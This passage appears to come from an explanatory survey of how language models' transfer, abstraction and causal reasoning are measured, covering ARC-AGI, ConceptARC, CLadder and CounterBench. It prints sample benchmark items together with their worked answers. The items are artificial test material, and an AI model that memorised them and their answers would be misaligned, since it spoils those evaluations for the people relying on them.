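| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
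| Spotting made-up facts (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both copies improved greatly at mathematics. The copy that imitated solutions got much worse at tasks needing little reasoning, which is a clear case of harmful transfer. The other copy held steady or improved on those tasks.

Huan and colleagues summarize such results with a *transferability index*. For each group of tests, they average the relative gains, (new score − old score)/old score. They divide the average for the other field by the average for mathematics and multiply by 100. For tasks needing little reasoning, the index is +29 for training with reinforcement learning and −41 for training on worked solutions.

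The index is easily distorted. The reinforcement-learning model's planning score rose from 10.7 to 65.4, a relative gain of over 500%, and this one test accounts for almost nine-tenths of the model's average gain on the four tests of reasoning outside mathematics. Without it, the model's average gain falls to about 26%, and the average for the copy trained on worked solutions falls to roughly zero. Dividing by the gain in mathematics also inflates the index when that gain is small. A third copy, trained on shorter solutions, improved so little at mathematics that its index for other reasoning was +742.

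The low scores also make it unclear what transferred. A fall from 35.7% to 2.3% is hard to explain as lost knowledge. The model may have stopped giving its answers in the format the scoring program requires. Similarly, the model had no earlier training in following instructions, so some of the gains may have come from learning to finish an answer properly, which would still be transfer, but of a much simpler skill than reasoning.

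Huan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning does less damage because it changes the model less. They compared each model before and after training, and found smaller shifts with reinforcement learning, both in the model's internal activity and in the probabilities it gave to possible next words. This explanation fits most of the results, but on the tasks needing little reasoning, the internal shift was almost the same for the two main copies (36.9 and 38.2), though their scores were far apart. Either the measure is incomplete or the size of the change doesn't fully explain the results. The controlled experiment also used only one model of modest size and one field of training.

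A model can learn from examples in its prompt without any change to its connection strengths. The learning curve then counts examples instead of practice images, and a tester could check whether examples of one new task reduce the number needed for the next. But the learning normally ends with the conversation. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term storage in the ten-domain scheme, which means that little of what it learned would have remained the next day to transfer.

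### When nobody knows what is new to the model

Gick and Holyoak asked their students whether they had met the tumour problem before, and in one experiment they discarded the answers of a student who had. Nobody can reliably check this for a language model. The problem has been in print since the 1940s, so a model that suggests converging rays may have processed the solution many times in training. Developers seldom publish the training data, and a model's own report of what it trained on is not good evidence.

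This undermines each way of measuring transfer. Comparing learning curves requires a learner without the earlier experience, which usually doesn't exist for a finished model. Calculating the bound requires samples from the source as well as the target. Chollet's formula requires *P* and *E*, and if a model has already trained on the task in some form, *P* could be nearly 1 without anyone knowing.

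Huan and colleagues' controlled experiment compared copies of one model, which isolates the effect of the extra training, so the training in mathematics did cause the changes. But Qwen3's original training data are not public, and they presumably included a great deal of science and programming. The training in mathematics may have taught the model something that applies to programming, or it may have made it better at using what it already knew about programming. The scores are compatible with both explanations.

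Training a model from scratch on known data would show what it has already seen, but this is affordable only for small models. Otherwise, testers can write new tasks after the model's training has finished. A task's date can prove that the model hasn't trained on that task, but the model may still have trained on many others with similar solutions. By Chollet's measure of distance, those other tasks determine whether the transfer is near or far.

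## Tests of abstract thought

A test of whether a system can discover a rule must use rules that the system hasn't already learned. François Chollet tried to do this with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of coloured-grid puzzles, each with its own rule. The puzzles need no language and draw only on core knowledge of things like objects, counting and simple geometry.

The puzzle below is in the same style, but each grid is a single row. Each number stands for a colour: 0 is the black background, 1 is blue, 2 red, 3 green, 4 yellow and 5 grey. People see the colours, while language models usually receive the numbers.

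| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 3 3 3 0 1 0 2 2 0 0 | 3 3 3 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| Example 2 | 2 0 3 3 3 3 0 1 1 0 | 0 0 3 3 3 3 0 0 0 0 |
| Example 3 | 3 3 0 1 0 4 4 4 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 4 4 4 0 0 |
| Test | 2 2 0 5 5 5 5 0 1 0 | ? |

In example 1, only the green bar remains. The rule might be to keep the leftmost bar, the green bar or the longest bar. In example 2, the leftmost bar is red and disappears, so the rule isn't to keep the leftmost bar. In example 3, a green bar disappears, so the rule isn't to keep green bars either. Keeping the longest bar fits all three examples. The longest bar in the test row is grey, so the answer is 0 0 0 5 5 5 5 0 0 0.

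### How ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 work

The original puzzles from 2019 are now called ARC-AGI-1. A harder set followed in 2025, and *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes how both work. A puzzle typically has two to five example pairs, with grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The test-taker has to produce the whole output grid, and one wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Test-takers usually get two attempts per test grid.

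ARC-AGI-1 has 800 public puzzles, half of them for training. Another 100 are private and used only in contests, where entries run without internet access. In 2024 the organizers added 100 "semi-private" puzzles for testing companies' models. These models usually run on the companies' own computers, so testers have to send the puzzles to the companies, which makes this set less secure than the private one.

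Four contests used the same 100 private puzzles. The organizers gave out about 10,000 scores on them, and each score could help an entrant tune a program to those puzzles. The human baseline was also unclear. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, but a larger group averaged only 64% on the public evaluation puzzles, which are supposed to be somewhat easier.

For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people in person, paying them $115–150 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each puzzle solved. They kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved at least part of it within two attempts. The average time per puzzle was 2.7 minutes, though *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on an interactive successor, gives about five minutes, compared with half a minute for ARC-AGI-1. People can solve 100% of the final set in the sense that at least two people solved each puzzle,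 but participants solved only 66% of the test grids they attempted.

The new puzzles combine several rules. In one, the solver has to cut the grid down to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes outside it and fit them into holes of the same shape. In another, the colour of a shape's outline determines which side to stack the shapes on. There are 120 semi-private and 120 private puzzles, and average human accuracy on the sets differs by no more than one percentage point.

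### From 3% to over 90%

In May 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues regard scores under 5% as noise. The best score reached 84.6% in February 2026, and in July the ARC Prize foundation, which runs the tests, verified a score of 92.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI itself reports 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Frontier models now score well above the average human participant.

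People have used three main methods on these puzzles. The oldest is *program search*. A developer writes a list of basic operations, such as finding the bars in a grid or deleting an object, and a computer tries combinations of them until one reproduces every example. With 50 operations, there are 2,500 two-step programs, which a computer can check in moments, but about 39 trillion eight-step programs. Program search worked fairly well on ARC-AGI-1. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that most puzzles in that set take only one or two steps. The best entry in the 2020 contest solved 20% of the private puzzles, and all the entries combined solved 49%, mostly with variants of brute-force search. The 2020 winner scores 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2.

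*Training at test time* means adjusting a neural network's connection strengths for each puzzle it is given. Each puzzle has only two to five examples, so developers make more, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping colours, and fine-tune the network on them before it answers. The ARChitects, who won the 2024 contest using this method, solved 53.5% of ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles. Their system scored 2.5% on ARC-AGI-2.

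Current frontier models use *long reasoning*. A model writes out a possible rule, checks it against the examples and tries another if that one fails, sometimes for many pages. In late 2024 a preview version of o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $200 per puzzle, and 88% at an estimated $20,000 per puzzle. Because costs can be this high, ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost and leaves out systems that cost $10,000 or more to run. Contest entries have a budget of about $50 for 120 puzzles. The 2025 winner, NVARC, scored 24.03% under limits of this kind, so its score is weak evidence of how it would compare with a frontier model on equal terms.

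AlexNot, a 2026 program with no neural network, is at the other extreme. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe how it looks for the program that most compactly describes a puzzle's examples, counting both the program's complexity and its errors. In the bar puzzle, "keep the longest bar" makes no errors and is shorter than a program that lists the three answers, which also makes none. AlexNot uses an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters programs and keeps the better ones, guided by explicit routines that look for patterns.

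AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. This is slightly above third place in the 2025 contest (12.64%) and not much more than half of NVARC's score, so Case and Danger overstate the result when they call it on par with the top three. The contest scores also come from hidden puzzles, while anyone can look at the public ones. Combining AlexNot with NVARC gave 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which suggests that the two solve partly different puzzles. Still, the result shows that cheap search can solve a fair number of puzzles that o3 failed in 2025. It is less clear how much of the abstraction is AlexNot's own, because its knowledge of objects and patterns is built in. Botvinick and colleagues made the same objection to the handwriting program.

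### Right answers from unintended rules

Keeping the bar whose colour has the highest number also solves the bar puzzle. That number is 3 in the first two examples and 4 in the third, and in the test row it belongs to the grey bar, which is the right answer. But the numbers are arbitrary labels for the colours. If the test row had a long blue bar and a single green cell, this rule would keep the green cell instead of the blue bar.

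In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (first released as *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*), Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) found that models do use rules like this. They asked models to state the rule as well as give the answer, and graded the rules by hand. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, which is designed to vary one concept at a time (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023, *The ConceptARC Benchmark*). It has ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", and each puzzle has three test grids. A system that has grasped "inside" should solve most of the puzzles about it, however different they look.

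*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) found that GPT-4 was far behind people on ConceptARC, and that the version that received images did even worse. Newer models no longer trail people when given text. In Beger and colleagues' tests, o3 solved 77% of the grids from text, compared with 73% for people, who worked from pictures. Given pictures, o3 solved only 6%, or 29% if it could write and run code.

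The grades show a difference that is not visible in the scores. The table covers only correct answers, and the o3 results are for text with code allowed.

| Rule behind a correct answer | o3 | People |
|---|---|---|
| The intended rule | 72.7% | 74.0% |
| An unintended rule that fits the examples | 20.9% | 3.2% |
| A rule that doesn't fit the examples | 6.3% | 4.1% |
| Missing or unclear | 0.0% | 18.8% |

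About 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule other than the intended one, compared with about 7% of people's correct answers, or 9% excluding those without a clear rule. In one puzzle, the intended answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 got it right by picking the second-smallest of the least frequent numbers instead. In another, the task was to find the bottom shape in an overlapping stack, and Claude picked the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box.

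The rules that the models stated matched the grids they produced in more than 90% of cases, though a model may still have used a different rule from the one it stated. A better objection is that people saw only colours, so they couldn't have used the numbers. Beger and colleagues accept that people might take the same shortcuts if they worked from numbers. This weakens the comparison with people, but a model that depends on arbitrary numbers still hasn't found the abstraction that the puzzle was meant to test.

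With pictures, the scores instead understated the capacity for abstract thought. o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the grids but solved only 29%. It often misread the picture, so its low score partly reflected poor vision.

Beger and colleagues also replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&" in the public evaluation puzzles of both ARC benchmarks, which left the puzzles' rules unchanged. GPT-5.2's average score over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. They attribute the drop to training on ARC puzzles in the usual format. That is plausible, but rows of punctuation may also be harder than rows of digits for a language model to process, even if it never trained on ARC puzzles. The models that now lead ARC-AGI-2 score far higher on it than GPT-5.2 did, and the experiment doesn't show whether they would lose as much.

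### Using a rule in more than one way

Companies have since replaced the models whose rules Beger and colleagues graded. Some of the same researchers tested newer models for a related weakness in a later benchmark, *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026). They reason that someone who has learned a rule can do more with it than fill in one grid. For each of 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, they asked models to write a program that carries out the rule, judge whether five new input-output pairs follow it, invent a pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input.

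GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84–89% of the puzzles in the ordinary way. They passed all five tasks on far fewer, with Gemini at 58% and Claude at 38%. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest ordinary score of the five models, 63%, but passed all five tasks on 39% of the puzzles, slightly more than Claude. On 50 new puzzles, no model passed all five tasks on more than 8%.

Part of the drop is simple arithmetic, since a model that passes each task 85% of the time, independently, passes all five only 44% of the time. To separate this effect from a failure to understand the rule, Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every task. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given five different tasks, and in 20.2% when given the same task five times. Varying the tasks made some difference, but most of the failures seem to come from ordinary unreliability.

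The paper also reports that when a model had written a correct program but got another task wrong, its wrong answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time, and treats this as evidence that models contradict rules they have correctly stated. But a wrong answer would rarely agree with a correct program whatever caused the mistake, so the figure is roughly what one would expect. Each task was in a separate conversation, so the model couldn't consult its program. The benchmark has no human baseline for the five tasks, and many people who can solve a grid puzzle couldn't write the program.

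*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tests consistency more directly. Its generator makes new puzzles by combining a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action, and it produced 100 puzzles for each of ConceptARC's 16 concepts. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids, so a shortcut that works on one grid by luck is less likely to work on all ten. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test grids. It solved at least one of the ten in 93% of puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

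The 23% is low, but if the model had an independent 63% chance on every grid, it would get all ten right in only about 1% of puzzles, so it must apply some of the rules reliably. It did best on "center" (83%) and worst on "count" (33%), "same and different" (36%) and "order" (40%). The low counting score may reflect the format more than the concept, because the new puzzles show counts as stripes laid over the grid. On the original ConceptARC, o3 beat people at counting by 80% to 61%. Mondorf and colleagues tested only openly available models, and frontier models may be more consistent.

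They also trained a tiny network, with about 18 million parameters, only on these puzzles. With three examples of each puzzle, it solved 18% of the test grids. With 24 examples, it solved 77% and got all ten test grids right in 58% of puzzles, better than every language model in the study. By Chollet's definition, this improvement isn't a gain in intelligence, because the network needed eight times as many examples. It shows why a test of abstraction has to keep the number of examples small.

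### The dispute over letter strings

Before ARC, researchers often studied analogy with strings of letters. Asked what *ijkl* should change to if *abcd* changes to *abce*, most people say *ijkm*. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave GPT-3 and 57 university students problems like this, including some much harder ones, and GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types. The researchers concluded that GPT-3 had developed the ability to reason by analogy without being specifically trained to do so.

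The alphabet is among the most common sequences in text, so GPT-3 might have been repeating familiar patterns. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, raised this objection and tested GPT-3 on less familiar versions of the problems. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used invented alphabets. Some had between two and 20 letters out of place, and others consisted of symbols.

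Suppose *b* and *u* swap places, so that the alphabet runs *a u c d* … *s t b v*. If *aucd* changes to *auce*, then *qrst* should change to *qrsb*, because *b* now follows *t*. Someone who used the usual alphabet out of habit would answer *qrsu*.

Lewis and Mitchell gave these problems to 263 people and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the simple ones, people did nearly as well as with the normal alphabet, but the models' accuracy fell sharply. On the complicated ones, people and models did badly with either alphabet, so those results are less informative. In puzzles with a grid of digits, moving the blank space away from its usual corner lowered the models' accuracy but not people's, while replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to either.

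Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that language models can solve the altered problems too. The disagreement is partly about what the altered problems measure. A solver has to see the analogy and also look up each letter's place in an unfamiliar alphabet, and a wrong answer doesn't show which of these failed. Lewis and Mitchell did check that the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one, but a problem may need several such steps, so this doesn't fully answer the objection. The drop in performance is good evidence that the models were fragile, but weaker evidence that they couldn't see the analogy.

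The experiments included no model later than GPT-4 and none trained to reason at length, so they don't show whether current models have the same weakness. But GPT-5.2 did worse on the ARC puzzles when symbols replaced digits, which suggests that some of the fragility persisted after GPT-4.

### Rules for invented languages

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, September 2026) uses even less familiar material to test the claim that language models only reproduce surface patterns, such as which words tend to follow which. The researchers described strange languages to five models in plain English, without any sample output. A correct answer would look very unlike ordinary text, so a model that relied only on surface patterns should get it wrong.

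One set of tasks uses pairs of letters that are rare in English. In one condition, the prompt presented the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. A model might use the pairs simply because they appeared in the prompt, so another condition listed the same pairs but asked for a story in ordinary English. For GPT-4o, the rare pairs typically made up 57% of the letter pairs in the new-language stories and 0.2% in the English ones. Two other models showed a similar difference. A version of Llama not trained to follow instructions barely used the rare pairs in either condition.

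In another set, the models had to add a second, irrelevant verb to each sentence. All five chose less closely related verbs when the instructions asked for unrelated ones. The hardest tasks were translations that combined new words, endings and word order. In one, the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt, yet some models still produced a few answers that matched it exactly, which is very hard to explain by copying. Zimmerman and colleagues also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 telltale strings from their tasks and found only one, in unrelated contexts.

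They call what the models did *meaning-mediated abstraction*, by which they mean that the content of the instruction shaped the output even though familiar patterns favored a different one. The translations support this well. The stories are weaker evidence, since mixing in listed letter pairs on request takes little abstraction. The claim the researchers refute is also extreme, and they say they have shown only that such abstraction exists, not that it is reliable or resembles human understanding. Because they claim only that some models can do this, failures by other models wouldn't prove them wrong.

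Their tasks also test a different part of abstraction from the ARC puzzles. In ARC, the solver has to find the rule, while here the prompt states it and the model has to apply it to new material. A model could do one well and the other poorly, as o3 did when it stated the right rule for a picture but drew the wrong grid.

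## Tests of causal reasoning in written problems

Writers often state causes outright, so a model can learn from text that smoking causes cancer without working it out. A written test of causal understanding therefore needs questions whose answers the test-taker has to derive. Most such tests build on the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorted causal questions into three levels.

### The ladder of causation

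Suppose a hospital treats some of its patients for an infection, and its doctors give the treatment mainly to severe cases.

| | Severe | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all patients | 50% | 50% |
| Share who get the treatment | 80% | 20% |
| Recover if treated | 50% | 90% |
| Recover if untreated | 40% | 80% |

The first rung of Pearl's *ladder of causation* is *association*, or what tends to go with what. Of the treated patients, 80% are severe cases, and of the untreated, only 20% are. The hospital's records therefore show

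P(recovery | treated) = 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%

P(recovery | untreated) = 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 80% = 72%

On these figures the treatment looks harmful.

The second rung is *intervention*, or what would happen if somebody set a variable to a value from outside, written do(*X* = *x*). If the hospital treated everyone, half of the treated patients would be severe cases, and the same would be true of the untreated if it treated no one:

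P(recovery | do(treated)) = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%

P(recovery | do(untreated)) = 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 80% = 60%

So the treatment helps. The records are misleading because severity is a *confounder*, a common cause of treatment and recovery.

The third rung is the *counterfactual*, which concerns how a particular past case would have turned out if something had been different. For example, if a severely ill patient was treated and recovered, would she have recovered without the treatment? We can't answer this from the table without a further assumption, and a structural causal model shows why.

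A *structural causal model* has one equation for each variable, which gives its value from its direct causes and from background factors that the model leaves unexplained. (Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect gives the *causal graph*.) To represent an intervention, one deletes the equation for treatment and writes in "treated". For the counterfactual, let the background factor behind recovery be a number *U* from 1 to 100, with every value equally likely. Suppose a severe patient recovers with treatment if *U* is 50 or less, and without treatment if *U* is 40 or less. This matches the table. The calculation then takes three steps:

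1. She was treated and recovered, so her *U* is between 1 and 50.
2. Change the treatment to "untreated" and leave her *U* alone.
3. She still recovers if *U* is 40 or less, which covers 40 of the 50 possible values.

The chance that the treatment was necessary is therefore 20%.

The 20% answer assumes that the treatment never harms anyone. Suppose instead that untreated severe patients recover if *U* is above 60. Their recovery rate is still 40%, and even a perfect clinical trial would give the same results as before. But now none of the treated patients who recovered would have recovered without the treatment, so the answer is 100%. The 20% also assumes there is no other confounder. If doctors preferred to treat the fitter of the severe patients, the 50% and 40% would not be a fair comparison.

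### Recalled facts and derived answers

Two papers first posted in 2023 represent the two sides of the debate over causal reasoning in language models. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues tested models on finding causal graphs, on counterfactuals and on the causes of events, and other researchers have cited the results as evidence that causal inference emerges in large models. In *Causal Parrots*, Matej Zečević and colleagues argued that models may only repeat causal statements from their training text. Both views may be partly right. A model that has read a lot of medicine can say that severity affects recovery, which is useful, but it needs a different skill to get from 58% and 72% to 70% and 60%.

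Memorization and causal reasoning are hard to tell apart when the test material is familiar. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, checked whether models such as GPT-4 had memorized the causal graphs that researchers commonly use as tests, many of them from the 1990s. They scored answers by *F1*, which is 1 when the model lists every correct item and nothing else, and 0 when it gets none right. Given only the name of a small graph, the model scored 1 for listing the variables in "Cancer", 0.75 for "Asia" and 0.60 for "Earthquake". Nobody could deduce a list of variables from such a name, so this is good evidence of memorization. When also given the variables, the model drew every arrow correctly in all three graphs, though medical knowledge could explain some of those arrows, such as one from smoking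 to lung cancer.

The models were then tested on four graphs that scientists had published too recently for the models to have trained on them. Given only a graph's name, the models scored zero on all four. On one of these graphs, about Alzheimer's disease, a method that has the model build the graph step by step scored 0.54, compared with 0.93 on "Asia". Some of the gap may come from the Alzheimer's graph itself, which includes an arrow if at least two of five experts agreed on it, and the experts disagreed a good deal. Adding the model's suggestions to a statistical method that looks for causes in data raised the score to 0.67, so the suggestions are useful even if they are only recalled facts.

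### How CLadder makes its questions

CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, is meant to remove the need for recalled facts by putting all the necessary information in the question. A program picks a causal graph, a type of question from one of the three rungs, and a set of probabilities. It calculates the correct answer, which is always yes or no, using Pearl's mathematics. Then it fills in a template with a story, so that the variables become husbands and alarm clocks, for example.

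*METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a first-rung question about an imaginary world in which nothing matters except what the question mentions. A husband affects his wife and an alarm clock, and the wife also affects the clock. The husband sets the alarm with probability 77%. It rings 76% of the time if he sets it and 26% if he doesn't. Is the alarm more likely to ring than not? The probability that it rings is 0.77 × 76% + 0.23 × 26%, or about 64.5%, so the answer is yes.

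Because the program can always make new questions, nobody can memorize the answers. But the questions supply everything needed to answer them, so CLadder doesn't test whether the available evidence justifies a causal conclusion at all, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out. The paper treats this judgement as a routine part of real decisions. In the hospital, somebody has to ask whether severity is the only confounder, but a CLadder question would already give the answer.

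GPT-4 scored 62% in the original study. Recent models often exceed 90%, and some researchers have taken this as evidence that these models can do formal causal inference.

### A classifier that knows nothing about causes

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, dispute that reading. They generated 9,866 new questions with the CLadder program, then repeatedly trained a random forest on some of them and tested it on the rest. A *random forest* combines the votes of many decision trees, each a series of simple checks. The checks used only surface features, such as the length of the question, the first, second and last percentages in it, and whether it contained words like "increase" or "instead of". The forest answered 87% of the test questions correctly.

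It can do this because the program leaves patterns in its questions. Many questions about the average effect of a treatment give the outcome's probability without the treatment, then with it, and ask whether the treatment would make the outcome more likely. Comparing those two numbers gives the right answer almost every time, even when the question contains as many as seven numbers. This rule would give the wrong answer for the hospital's overall figures, since 58% is less than 72% although the treatment helps. In questions about *collider bias*, where two independent causes share an effect, the answer depends only on the wording. It is always no to "does *X* affect *Y*" and always yes to "does *X* not affect *Y*".

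Language models can learn such patterns too. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned four open models that had probably not trained on CLadder. All four scored between 52% and 64% before fine-tuning, above 80% after 2,000 examples, and above 94% after 16,000. The small models improved about as fast as the large ones. CLadder questions have been online since 2023, so commercial models may well have trained on them.

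Clarke and colleagues also removed parts of the questions. Taking out the causal graph, the background conditions or both lowered the scores of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed the first probability, the second or all of them, which made the answer impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. They conclude that the models most likely score high because they learned superficial patterns from CLadder data.

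### What a good guesser would score

A model that reasoned about causes could still score above chance with numbers missing, so the argument from the missing numbers is too strict in assuming that its accuracy would drop to 50%. Suppose a question asks whether treatment increases recovery, and the only number left is 80% recovery with treatment. If the missing number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, "yes" is right four times out of five. Averaged over all possible values of the remaining number, the best guess is right 75% of the time, and the models scored below that.

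Everyday knowledge still helps when all the numbers are removed from a question. Clarke and colleagues generated questions with ordinary words, and in one of CLadder's standard settings each of the 37 everyday stories has causes that always work in the same direction. A sensible person forced to answer yes or no would guess from the story, but that isn't causal inference. A better test would offer "there isn't enough information" as an answer and count how often models choose it.

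Removing the graph is also weaker evidence than it seems. Roughly a quarter of the questions, like the one about the alarm clock, concern only probabilities or correlations, so their answers don't depend on the graph. For many others, the story makes the graph fairly obvious. For example, a doctor who saw the hospital's table would adjust for severity without being given the graph. Repeating the experiment with nonsense words would be more convincing.

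In a further experiment, Clarke and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the same question 100 times, then removed one small piece of text at a time. In one case, dropping "hard" from "hard-working" cut its accuracy from 100% to about zero. It answered an almost identical question correctly only 8% of the time, even with the full text. A reliable reasoner would not behave this way. But the model was probably answering without working through the problem, because GPT-5.2 got 99.1% of questions of this type right when it was allowed to reason and 74.9% when it wasn't.

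### Whether frontier models use the same shortcuts

Clarke and colleagues don't say whether the models were allowed to reason step by step when parts of the questions were missing. On complete questions, they tested several models with and without step-by-step reasoning, and the results by type can be used to check their explanation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the random forest and GPT-5.5.

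| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5, no reasoning | GPT-5.5, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of treatment | 96.8 | 96.2 | 99.6 |
| Effect on those who were treated | 99.0 | 81.6 | 88.6 |
| Collider bias | 100.0 | 56.9 | 94.5 |
| Overall probability | 93.8 | 82.8 | 98.9 |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6 | 70.1 | 94.0 |
| **All ten types** | **86.8** | **81.4** | **94.7** |

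Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored barely above chance on CLadder's collider bias questions, which have the simplest pattern in the benchmark. A model that had learned CLadder's patterns should get nearly all of them right. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 58.6% and 69.7% on these questions. On deterministic counterfactuals, which use fixed rules instead of probabilities, the forest found no useful pattern, yet GPT-5.5 got 94% right with reasoning. The patterns the forest used can't explain that score, though a subtler one could.

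GPT-5.5 also did equally well on the public CLadder questions and the new ones, so it hadn't just memorized the public set. It scored 94.2% on the easy version and 94.5% on a "hard" version in which the program reverses the usual direction of the causes. A model that relied on knowing each story's usual direction would have done much worse on the hard version.

So Clarke and colleagues are right that a high CLadder score is not enough to show causal inference. A new model should have to beat 87%, not 50%. Their stronger conclusion, that learned shortcuts most likely explain the scores, is more plausible for models that answer immediately than for models that reason first.

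### The results on CounterBench

As a last check, Clarke and colleagues used a different benchmark, *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,200 counterfactual questions with invented words. The answer is yes for half of them and no for the other half. In one question, Nuv causes Splee, Blen and Druk. Plog happens if Druk does not, and Plog causes Skrim. Either Skrim or Druk is enough to cause Zimb, Zimb causes Yurd, and Yurd causes Wrox. The question is whether Wrox would still happen without Nuv and Splee.

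Without Nuv there is no Druk. The absence of Druk causes Plog, which causes Skrim, then Zimb, Yurd and Wrox, so the answer is yes. Someone who overlooked the "not" would say no. Two doctoral students who knew causal inference and had practised with guidelines averaged 97.75% on 200 questions.

When Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers, commercial models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 48.6% and 52.2%. These scores may understate the models' ability, because the prompt can change results a great deal. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 52.8% with a plain prompt and 75.8% when told to set out the causal graph and work through the question. It reached 89.4% with worked examples and instructions to trace each event in turn and check the result.

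That can't be the whole explanation, because Clarke and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning turned on, and they scored 50.3% and 52.1%. These models can probably follow a chain of stated rules, since a 2024 model can do so with guidance and both scored over 93% on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals. They may have interpreted "causes" differently from what the test intends. A score of 50% on a balanced test can also mean that a model gave the same answer every time, as several models did in Chen and colleagues' results. Counting the yes and no answers separately would show whether that happened here. Until someone explains the result, it is weak evidence about what the models can do.

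The random forest got 79.1% on CounterBench. This says more about the benchmark than about causal reasoning, because the forest doesn't trace any causes. A plain chain of causes always gives "no" when its first link is gone, so a "yes" needs extra wording, such as an "or" between two events, and clues like this may be enough. CounterBench therefore seems to have surface patterns of its own, and a model could score well on it without reasoning either. (It is odd that the forest did so much better here than on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals, which are the closest match. Clarke and colleagues themselves call the result surprising.)

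The four open models scored about 50% on CounterBench before fine-tuning, and between 59% and 72% after training on 4,000 CLadder questions, so at least some of what they learned from CLadder carried over. This complicates the argument further. If the frontier models owed their CLadder scores to similar training, we would expect them to beat chance on CounterBench too, and they didn't.

### Replacing the names

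Another way to separate recalled facts from inference is to hide the words that prompt the recall. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) replaced variable names with placeholders, so that "smoking" became *X*₁ and "cancer" became *X*₂, but kept the numbers and the correct answer the same. A test-taker who works from the graph and the numbers should do equally well on both versions.

The study used CLadder and two multiple-choice benchmarks, CRASS (counterfactuals about everyday situations) and e-CARE (everyday causes and effects). The table shows average accuracy for nine large open-weight models.

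| | Original words | Placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| CLadder, intervention questions | 64.2% | 57.5% |
| CRASS | 91.6% | 62.0% |
| e-CARE | 81.1% | 63.0% |

Five smaller models showed the same pattern on CLadder. They lost 7.6 points on intervention questions, 2.7 on counterfactuals and nothing on association. The losses were largest on questions whose story matched a well-known fact; for example, the models lost 21 points on questions about vaccines.

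The big drops on CRASS and e-CARE are the least informative. CLadder's questions contain the numbers needed to answer them, but questions in the other two benchmarks require knowledge of the things they mention, and Yu and Zhou replaced every noun. If a question asks what would have happened had a man dropped an *X*₁ on the *X*₂, nobody can tell whether anything would break. People would presumably do much worse on the altered questions too, but there is no human baseline for them.

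The CLadder result is better evidence, though some of the altered questions are garbled. In one, the numbers are still for people who "drink coffee", while the question asks about the effect of "*X*₂ coffee". Yu and Zhou acknowledge that a few phrases are ungrammatical but don't think this explains the pattern.

A more serious limit is that the models had to answer immediately in the main experiments. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first, lost 3.2 points on CLadder, about half the average loss for the nine large models, although many of its answers were in a form the scoring program couldn't read. Clarke and colleagues reported that GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.1% on CLadder's own version with nonsense words, almost the same as with ordinary ones. The dependence on familiar names therefore seems real in models that answer immediately, but may largely disappear on CLadder when a strong model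 can reason first.

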